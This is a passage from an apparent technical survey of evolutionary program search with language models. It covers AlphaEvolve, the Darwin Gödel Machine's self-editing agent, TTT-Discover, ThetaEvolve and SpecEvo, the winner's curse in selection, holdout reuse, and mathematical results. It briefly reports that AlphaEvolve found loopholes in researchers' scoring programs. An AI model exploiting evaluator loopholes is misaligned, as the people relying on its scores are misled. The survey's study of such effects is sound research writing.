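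p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T)

The bottom of the fraction adds up the same expression for all candidates, so that the probabilities sum to 1. *T* is called the temperature. A low temperature favours the best candidates and a high one spreads the choice more evenly. With five candidates, the rule works out as follows:

| Rank | Weight at T = 1 | Chance at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.2 | Chance at T = 0.2 |
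|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33.3% | 3,125 | 70.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.0% | 243 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.3% | 32 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.7% | 1 | 0.02% |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use ranks for the same reason ERA does, because scores have different scales on different tasks. But the effect of a given temperature still depends on the size of the population. With 100 candidates, the best has a 2 per cent chance of being selected at *T* = 1 and only about a 6 per cent chance at *T* = 0.2, so a setting that is nearly greedy early in a search becomes much less greedy as the population grows.

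SpecEvo changes how it selects programs as it runs. It weights each candidate by *r* raised to the power −β, where *r* is the candidate's rank, and lowers β from 2.0 to 0.3 as progress slows. With five candidates, this reduces the chance of picking the best from 68 to 26 per cent, so the search selects lower-ranked programs more often.

Whenever one of AIRA2's eight workers becomes free, the system gives it one parent program to modify or two to combine. The worker is an agent that can study the data, run small experiments and fix its own errors before it submits a program. Simple bugs should therefore give fewer good ideas low scores than in searches that score the first version of the code. Because a single candidate can take hours of work, the number of candidates is a poor measure of AIRA2's budget.

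### Evolving an object, a search or a general method

The same loop can evolve different kinds of candidates. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) explains the options using the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of four points. In a traditional program, the candidate would be the graph itself. The program would start with a random graph, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that help.

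FunSearch instead evolved a program that builds the graph. Calling a language model takes far more compute than moving a line in the graph, so this makes sense only if the search needs far fewer steps. Georgiev and colleagues argue that it often does, because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre graphs where a traditional search gets stuck may have none. This argument applies best to problems with regular solutions, because an irregular solution may have no short program.

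AlphaEvolve's *search mode* evolves programs that search for a construction. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of constructions. Each program tries to improve the best construction found so far. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. The final construction may result from a series of programs, and the last one might fail if it started from scratch. The user can check the construction but may learn little from the program that found it.

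In *generalizer mode*, the candidate must solve the problem for every size *n*, such as any number of points, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues hoped that AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and turn it into a general construction. They found this harder than search mode, but it led to some of their most interesting results. A high score is evidence only about the sizes the evaluator tried, so a proof is still needed to show that the method works for all *n*.

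This choice sets the search space before the first cycle. A program that works only for 50 points can win in search mode, but generalizer mode would give it a low score at other sizes, even if it found a record at 50.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

In most of the systems described so far, the candidates improve while the searcher stays much the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a coding agent the candidate and lets it edit itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

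Wang and colleagues and the developers of TTT-Discover, described below, change the language model itself. The systems differ in what a search can improve:

| System | What changes during the search | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The candidate programs and, optionally, the prompts | The model's weights, the evaluator and the rules for managing the population |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools, prompts and way of working | The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents |
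| TTT-Discover | The candidates and a small set of weights added to the model | The model's original weights, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents |
| ThetaEvolve | The candidate programs and the model's weights | The evaluator and the rules for managing the population |

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children but giving every agent some chance. The parent receives the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and implements it in a copy of itself. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

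Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. To save money, they tested each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more. In the SWE-bench search, they tested only the strongest agents on the full 200 tasks. One SWE-bench run still took about two weeks.

Some of the changes were simple, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and replace a short piece of text instead of rewriting the file. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The extra attempts probably raise the cost of each task, and the gain in score comes partly from them and partly from better tools.

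| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Full Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

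The tests with other models are good evidence that the evolved code does not depend on the quirks of one model, though the gain ranges from 10 points with o3-mini to about 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved on Polyglot, which suggests that its better editing tools are useful for programming in general. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

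The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the search tasks overstated the gain, but most of it remained on the full benchmark. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench was measured on tasks that were also used to select the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications instead of its improved descendants. Scores rose early on and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest agent, so one bad change made further progress difficult. Both versions finished below the full system. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a greedy search would have discarded them.

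The claim that the agent gets better at improving itself assumes that an agent that fixes more software bugs is also better at redesigning agents. But an agent could score well and still have poor descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by judging an agent's whole line of descent.

### TTT-Discover: training the model on one problem

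The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its language model fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares searching with a fixed model to a student who keeps guessing without learning. The paper's system, TTT-Discover, trains the model during the search on the problem being solved. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

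Standard reinforcement learning raises the average score. In a search for a record, the average hardly matters, since one excellent candidate is worth more than a thousand decent ones. TTT-Discover therefore weights each candidate by

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

*R* is the candidate's score, and the average is over all candidates made from the same parent. Training makes candidates with *w* above 1 more likely and those with *w* below 1 less likely. Suppose four candidates score 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.84. With β = 1, their weights are almost equal. With β = 50, they are about 0.16, 0.26, 0.43 and 3.16, so training strongly favours the best candidate and discourages the rest. A large β makes training unstable early on, while a small one has little effect once the improvements become tiny. The system therefore adjusts β for each parent, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from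 its original behaviour.

The rule for choosing parents resembles ERA's, with a bonus for candidates that have rarely been chosen. A parent's value is its best child's score, not the average score of its children.

A typical run has 50 steps and costs about $500. At each step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 64 candidates from each of eight parents, for a total of 25,600 per run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with 25,600 independent samples from the same model, and with OpenEvolve on the same number of samples. They note that OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer, so the comparison with OpenEvolve is not entirely fair.

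Neither comparison shows what training adds to the search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, supplied the missing one by running the same search without training. They also tried an alternative in which the model writes down practical lessons and successful ideas and receives them in later prompts. All the methods below used gpt-oss-120b on three mathematical problems:

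| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover's search without training | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover with training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
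| The same search with written memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

The trained search scored better than the untrained search in all three cases. On the first problem, independent sampling beat both searches that had neither training nor memory, so feedback and selection do not guarantee a better result. Written memory did slightly better than training and, in the efficiency tests by Liu and colleagues, used over 80 per cent less computation. But Liu and colleagues took the scores for the trained search from the original paper instead of rerunning the training, and each figure is the best score found. The differences between memory and training are small enough that a few repeated runs could reverse them.

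The effect of combining search and training was much larger on GPU kernels, the small programs that do a graphics processor's basic calculations. For one operation used in predicting protein structures, the best kernel from independent sampling took 5,390 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, the best human entry in a competition took 1,371, and TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161. TTT-Discover's kernel was also faster than the human entries on three other processors that the search had not used for timing. The competition's organisers confirmed the approach but warned that its low-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in full-scale use. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

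### ThetaEvolve: does the model learn to evolve programs?

ThetaEvolve combines training with a large program database like OpenEvolve's. In each step, it picks 32 parents and has a small model write 16 children for each. A child that runs and gives a valid answer earns a reward based on its score. A reply is penalized if it contains no edit, leaves the program unchanged, crashes, or produces a program already in the database. Without the penalty for duplicates, the model could learn to copy the best program, because nearly every real change makes the score worse when it is close to the record.

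Wang and colleagues ran the trained and untrained versions three times each on four problems. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the trained version had a better average on all four after 65 steps than the untrained version had after 100. The gains were small. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the average was 1.521 with training and 1.549 without. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training helped much more on circle packing, where the average was 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without. These comparisons count programs, not computing time, so they leave out the computing time used for training.

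Wang and colleagues tested whether training raised scores only by teaching the model to format its edits correctly. They trained the smaller model with a reward for well-formed edits alone, and it did no better than the untrained model. They also ran new searches with a model that had been trained on circle packing, without training it further. It made faster progress than the original model, both on circle packing and on other problems. The model therefore seems to have learned something about improving programs that applies to more than one problem.

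The population was still essential. When every attempt started from the original program, training gave worse results than an evolutionary search with no training. A record-breaking program is so unlikely to appear in one step that the model rarely gets a useful example to learn from.

Liu and colleagues' results with ThetaEvolve are a reason for caution about the smaller gains. On the second autocorrelation inequality, their best run without training scored 0.9474, slightly above Wang and colleagues' best reported score with training, 0.9469.

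### Spending less on the expensive model

Much of the newest work tries to get the same results for less money. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that plans what to change, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code. This costs less than training the stronger model and preserves that model's programming ability.

Using a cheap model for everything can also work. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with a more expensive one on an autocorrelation problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but each word of its output cost about a thirtieth as much, and it beat the previously published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. They also saw runs that used only the strongest models do worse than runs that sometimes used a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

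SpecEvo, from October 2026, divides the work between cheap and expensive models. Four copies of a cheap model write and test programs continuously. After every 50 evaluations, another cheap model summarises what has worked, what has stopped improving and which errors keep recurring. This summary appears in 35 per cent of later prompts, to prevent one piece of advice from dominating the search. At longer intervals, an expensive model such as GPT-5 writes a program. If the search is going well, the expensive model combines good programs of different types. If progress has slowed, it repairs a weakness in the best program, and if the search is stuck, it tries an approach not yet in the population. The cheap models then write five variations on the result.

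Ha and colleagues tested SpecEvo on 176 tasks, including mathematical constructions, scheduling and finding equations that fit data. It matched or beat searches that used an expensive model throughout, and cut the cost of model calls by up to 80 per cent. One of the main comparisons gave every method three hours, and some rival systems can't test candidates in parallel, so part of SpecEvo's advantage there may be speed. Ha and colleagues report that it also did better than other cost-saving methods when each had the same number of model calls and evaluations. The saving applies only to language-model calls, so it would matter much less for a search in which each candidate takes hours to train.

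## Theory: why the selected winner looks better than it is

Cheaper models let a search score more candidates, but scoring more candidates makes it more likely that the winner was partly lucky. Suppose each score equals a candidate's true quality plus a random error. Choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors, so the winner's score is too high on average even though no individual score is biased. This is the *winner's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value and take the estimates at face value. The curse does not affect scores without noise, such as the score of a circle packing that passes an exact check.

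### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose *n* candidates are equally good, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then too high by the largest of the *n* errors. All *n* errors fall below *x* with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error does. The average size of the largest error follows from this:

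E(n) = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. A computer can evaluate it numerically, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that comes very close:

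E(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

E(n) is about 2.5 for 100 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. In the tomato example, one standard deviation of noise is about 1.3 percentage points, so luck adds about three points to the score of the best of 100 equal classifiers, which brings it to 83 per cent. The best of 1,000 would score about 84 per cent.

### When some candidates really are better

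Real candidates differ in quality. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation *s*, and the noise has standard deviation *e*, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The winner's score should then be E(n) × √(s² + e²) above average. On average, only this fraction of the lead is real:

s² / (s² + e²)

With *s* = 1 and *e* = 2, the fraction is one fifth. The winner of 100 candidates appears to be 2.5 × √5, or about 5.6, above average, but its expected true lead is only 1.1. Measuring every candidate *m* times and averaging the results divides the noise by √m:

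| Measurements per candidate | Noise in the average | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Measuring each candidate repeatedly makes the winner's score less inflated and helps the search pick a better winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats the inflated score and the poor choice as separate problems. When each candidate is measured once, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by 4.5. The winner's true quality also falls about 1.4 short of the best available candidate's, which should be 2.5 above average. Remeasuring only the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its quality but does not improve the choice.

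Measuring a candidate again uses up an evaluation that could have gone to a new one. With 400 evaluations, the expected true lead is 1.3 from scoring 400 candidates once each, 1.8 from scoring 100 candidates four times each, and 1.5 from scoring 10 candidates 40 times each. The curse also weakens as the candidates' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original figures.

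### A test on models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) compares this theory with real searches. In each round, a small Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions for a task. The search scored them on a small validation set and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 questions that the search never used.

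After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements. With 16 validation questions, the best rewrite's real lead over the others in its round was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead. The formula predicted this percentage to within about six points on average, once Hu and Tang counted only the noise that differs between candidates, because an error that raises all four scores equally doesn't affect which one wins. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because quality then doesn't follow a bell curve.

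They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance. With 16 validation questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. The larger validation set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for school mathematics.

In theory, when most changes do harm, a search should accept a change only if its apparent gain exceeds a threshold above zero. If the average change alters quality by *μ*, the best threshold for a single round with independent noise is −μe²/s². With *s* = 1, *e* = 2 and an average loss of 1 point, the threshold is 4 points. Yet none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried beat simple acceptance over whole runs.

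One possible reason is *lock-in*. When a lucky version wins, later versions have to beat its inflated score on the same questions. This makes even a simple acceptance rule stricter, and it may also cause the rule to reject real improvements. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation but do not prove it, and drawing new questions every round did not improve the result in the one setting they tried.

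A small set of fresh questions was more useful for reporting the gain. Scoring the first version and a late version on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, though the error that remained was still about as large as a typical gain.

### Noise, a particular sample and the wrong measure

A winner can disappoint for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

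| Failure | What happens to the tomato classifier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | One training run happened to use favourable random numbers | Repeat the run |
| Fitting the validation sample | The winner suits these 1,000 photographs | Score it on new photographs |
| Pursuing the wrong measure | The winner is more accurate but misses more diseased plants | Change the measure |

Repeating a run on the same photographs doesn't reveal that the winner suits only those photographs. More data of the right kind fixes the first two failures but not the third. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 leaves are diseased. The old classifier misses 20 of them and raises 180 false alarms, so it scores 80 per cent. The new one misses 60 and raises 100 false alarms, so it scores 84 per cent. A million more photographs would confirm the four-point gain, but the grower would still be worse off, because the new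 classifier misses more diseased leaves.

This third failure is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. The first is the winner's curse itself, which the paper illustrates with choosing basketball players by height alone. Measuring height more precisely would not help, because height is only part of what makes a good player. In the second, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes that a strong search reaches. In the third, the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure leaves the goal unchanged. In the fourth, someone deliberately exploits the measure.

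The second way is especially dangerous when the evaluator is a simulator or a trained model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average and the analyst has followed standard precautions, including splitting the data, yet the option with the highest predicted outcome is worthless. Choosing the highest prediction picks an option from a region with little data, where the model's errors are large but hardly affect its average accuracy.

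### A limit for candidates fixed in advance

Statistical theory can limit the damage from fitting the validation sample if the team chooses all its candidates before seeing any validation scores. Let *n* be the number of validation examples and *k* the number of candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, a single candidate's validation score differs from its true score by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to at least one of the *k* candidates is therefore at most *k* times as large. Setting that total equal to δ gives

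ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023. With at least 95 per cent probability, all 1,000 validation scores, including the winner's, are therefore within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. For a million candidates, the limit is only about 3.0 points, because *k* appears inside a logarithm. The bound holds even if the candidates make similar mistakes, but because it covers every candidate, it can be wider than necessary for the winner alone. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias.

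### Why feedback breaks the limit

In a tree or evolutionary search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, so the team can't list them in advance. Suppose each evaluation returns only "better" or "not better". After *k* evaluations there are 2^k possible histories (1,024 for *k* = 10), and each could lead the search to a different next candidate. A safe limit has to cover every candidate the search might have produced, so 2^k replaces *k* in the formula. For 1,000 evaluations and 10,000 examples, the limit rises from 2.3 points to about 19. Numerical scores carry more information than yes-or-no answers and can raise the limit further.

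Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this danger with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 for a *holdout set*, data kept back to check results. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set. With each attribute counted as a candidate fixed in advance, the formula would have allowed an error of only about 2.5 points. The holdout set had influenced the choice of attributes, so it no longer gave an independent check.

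### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the following methods limit what a search can learn from its validation data. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives the analyst free access to the training set but places a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's training score with its holdout score.
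2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose candidates don't overfit learns almost nothing about the holdout set except that the training scores are sound. The noise also keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answers. With a suitable budget, the number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of corrections stays well below n². In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, though its reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. When the data contained 20 weakly useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

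The method suits some searches better than others. A large neural network can memorise its training photographs and score almost 100 per cent on them, so every new version of the network could use up some of the budget. The theory allows the training score to be replaced with another estimate, such as the score on a second validation set.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. If a new entry beats the previous best score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. This allows far fewer possible sequences of replies than publishing a full score for every entry. For *k* entries scored on *n* test examples, the error in the best score is at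 most proportional to (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3), even if each entry depends on all earlier replies.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder rule against a simple attack. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that score at least 50 per cent and takes a majority vote among them. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions to an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels would produce a vote that scores about 61 per cent there but still 50 per cent on new data. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder kept the error to about what luck alone would produce. On 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, but that competition had shown little overfitting.

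The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 1,000 entries and 10,000 examples, it allows an error of roughly 16 points. Parallel searches weaken it further if each has its own ladder, because each then acts as a separate account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The compression argument

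These guarantees cover the worst case, and research agents may be far from it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) argues that a successful machine-learning strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. If another agent can reproduce the result from a very short description, the strategy can't depend on much detail about the validation set.

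The formal claim uses the same formula as before, with the number of possible descriptions in place of *k*. Suppose a message contains at most *B* tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. A fresh agent uses the message and the training data to build a model without seeing the validation set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's validation score is within

√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

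of its true score. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 10,000 validation examples, this is about 14 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. The case for low overfitting therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

One study used Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An "explorer" improved a training program using validation scores, in some cases for several hundred rounds. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a message of 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" then followed that message using only the training data. With 32 tokens, reproducers matched the explorer in 38 of 41 cases, and the three failures were all on two image tasks. The explorer's validation scores also stayed close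 to its scores on data it had never used.

Reproducers that received no message did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the messages carried useful information. But a reproducer counted as matching the explorer if the explorer's score was at most 5 per cent higher in relative terms. On a sentiment task where a similar search reached 94.3 per cent, a score of about 90 per cent would count as a match, and reproducers averaged 91.1 per cent even without a message. The result is more informative on tasks where the search made larger gains.

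In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, and it did as well on all eight datasets as it had with full scores. This feedback also gives a direct guarantee for the explorer's own model, whereas the compression formula covers only the reproducer's. With at most 50 evaluations and seven improvements, about 14 million histories could lead to the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, the resulting limit on the gap is 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for classification tasks gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

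Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorer overfit. They gave it the validation examples, told it to maximise the validation score by any means and, on some tasks, made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, its validation score was more than 10 per cent better than its score on unused data. Reproducers with 128-token messages matched none of these 38 results and failed to match 6 of the other 64. The explorer was training directly on validation examples, so this is good evidence that compression exposes blatant overfitting, but weaker evidence that it exposes the slow accumulation of small, lucky gains.

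The argument assumes that the reproducer gets information about the validation set only through the message. If the language model memorised validation examples during its original training, a short message could prompt it to recall them. The argument also requires that the limits on message length, evaluations and improvements be fixed before the search begins, and that the validation examples be a random sample of the cases that matter.

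Short descriptions protect against overfitting only when the validation set is large enough. Hu and Tang's candidates were just written instructions, yet 16 validation questions were too few to prevent inflated scores. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples in their main experiments. A short description also doesn't show that the search optimized the right measure. The rule "predict healthy unless very sure" takes only a few tokens and would raise accuracy on new photographs too, but the grower would lose more plants.

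## Case reports: discoveries and improvements the systems have produced

The most reliable discoveries by search systems come from mathematics, where a short program can often check a candidate exactly, without noise that could inflate its score. Reported gains in biology, forecasting and industry are harder to judge because they rest on measurements or simulations.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

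Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight.

Mathematicians had already solved some of the problems, so the best possible outcome on those was to match the known answer. On the others, AlphaEvolve's results can't show whether a better answer exists, because it finds examples, and an example usually gives a bound on one side only. One autocorrelation problem, for instance, is to find a constant that mathematicians knew to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992. A function that AlphaEvolve finds can lower the upper bound but can't raise the lower bound, which has to hold for every function.

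AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to famous conjectures, such as Sidorenko's and Sendov's, and found none. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, suggests that the conjectures may be true, or that AlphaEvolve may have tried the same obvious constructions that mathematicians had already tried but never reported.

Georgiev and colleagues report their failures, including problems they tried only briefly, so their figure of 23 out of 67 is more informative than a list of successes. It is still not a success rate for mathematics in general, because they could restate most of the problems as maximizing or minimizing a number, and on some they reran AlphaEvolve with a better prompt. Tao adds that AlphaEvolve did poorly in analytic number theory, even with expert hints, and better where good constructions have an algebraic structure.

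People also did much of the work. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The researchers wrote the scoring program, closed the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found in it, chose between search mode and generalizer mode, and wrote the prompt. The form of the score could matter a lot. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which most small changes to the arrangement would have left the same.

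Specialists in a problem's field always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. Even so, Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months, while the team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

### Finite-field Kakeya sets: from a score to a proof

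For a prime number *p*, the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 form a finite field when arithmetic on them keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. Three-dimensional space over this field has *p*³ points. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the whole space, for many large primes. Their full procedure had four steps:

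1. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds a Kakeya set for any suitable prime.
2. The researchers gave this program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and proved it in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. AlphaProof, another Google system, rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step.

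For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one of the new constructions needs at most

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points. That is 53 of the 125 points for *p* = 5 and 697 of the 2,197 for *p* = 13.

The Lean proof covers all primes of this type, including those the researchers never tried. It also shows where the formula comes from. The set is built from remainders of square numbers, and counting its points while allowing for overlaps is long but elementary. The improvement on the previous record is tiny, because the best earlier bound had the same *p*³ and *p*² terms and differed only in an unspecified error proportional to *p*.

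In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, and this explained why the size of the set has no simple formula. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and without an exact formula the researchers had nothing to compare with the sizes they had counted, so they checked the proof by hand.

They also thought for a while that the four-dimensional construction was a more noticeable improvement, until they found essentially the same one in a paper by Bukh and Chao. They had not given AlphaEvolve this paper, but its language model may have learned the construction during training, though Tao says this is still unclear. A formal proof could have shown that the construction was correct, but not that it was new.

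AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem was useful even though it was not the best. The problem concerns Nikodym sets, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built such sets by removing complicated surfaces from the space. After analysing them with Deep Think, the researchers realised that a purely random construction did better, which Tao calls an obvious thing to have tried. They then combined the two ideas by removing simpler surfaces at random and tidying up the result. This construction beat both earlier ones, and people wrote the proofs.

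In the two-dimensional version, a hint made a large difference. When the number of elements *q* in the field is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets that leave out about *q*^(3/2) of the *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out a number proportional to *q* ln *q*. For *q* = 10,201, *q*^(3/2) is about eleven times *q* ln *q*. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve that *q*^(3/2) was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately found sets of roughly the right kind and eventually matched the known size.

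Reading the winning program can also reveal something nobody was looking for. Quanta Magazine describes five mathematicians who wanted large values of the d-invariant, a measure of complexity for certain networks of permutations (ways of shuffling a deck of cards). AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. They studied the short version and found that these networks contain huge higher-dimensional cubes, which had gone unnoticed for 50 years. The score measured only the d-invariant, and the mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, recognised the cubes.

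### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, reported by Novikov and colleagues in May 2025, is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

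Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general form of such a method, which for 48 multiplications is

AB = L₁(A) R₁(B) P₁ + L₂(A) R₂(B) P₂ + … + L₄₈(A) R₄₈(B) P₄₈

Each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Each P is a fixed matrix that determines where the product goes in the answer. Each term therefore needs one multiplication, not counting multiplications by fixed weights.

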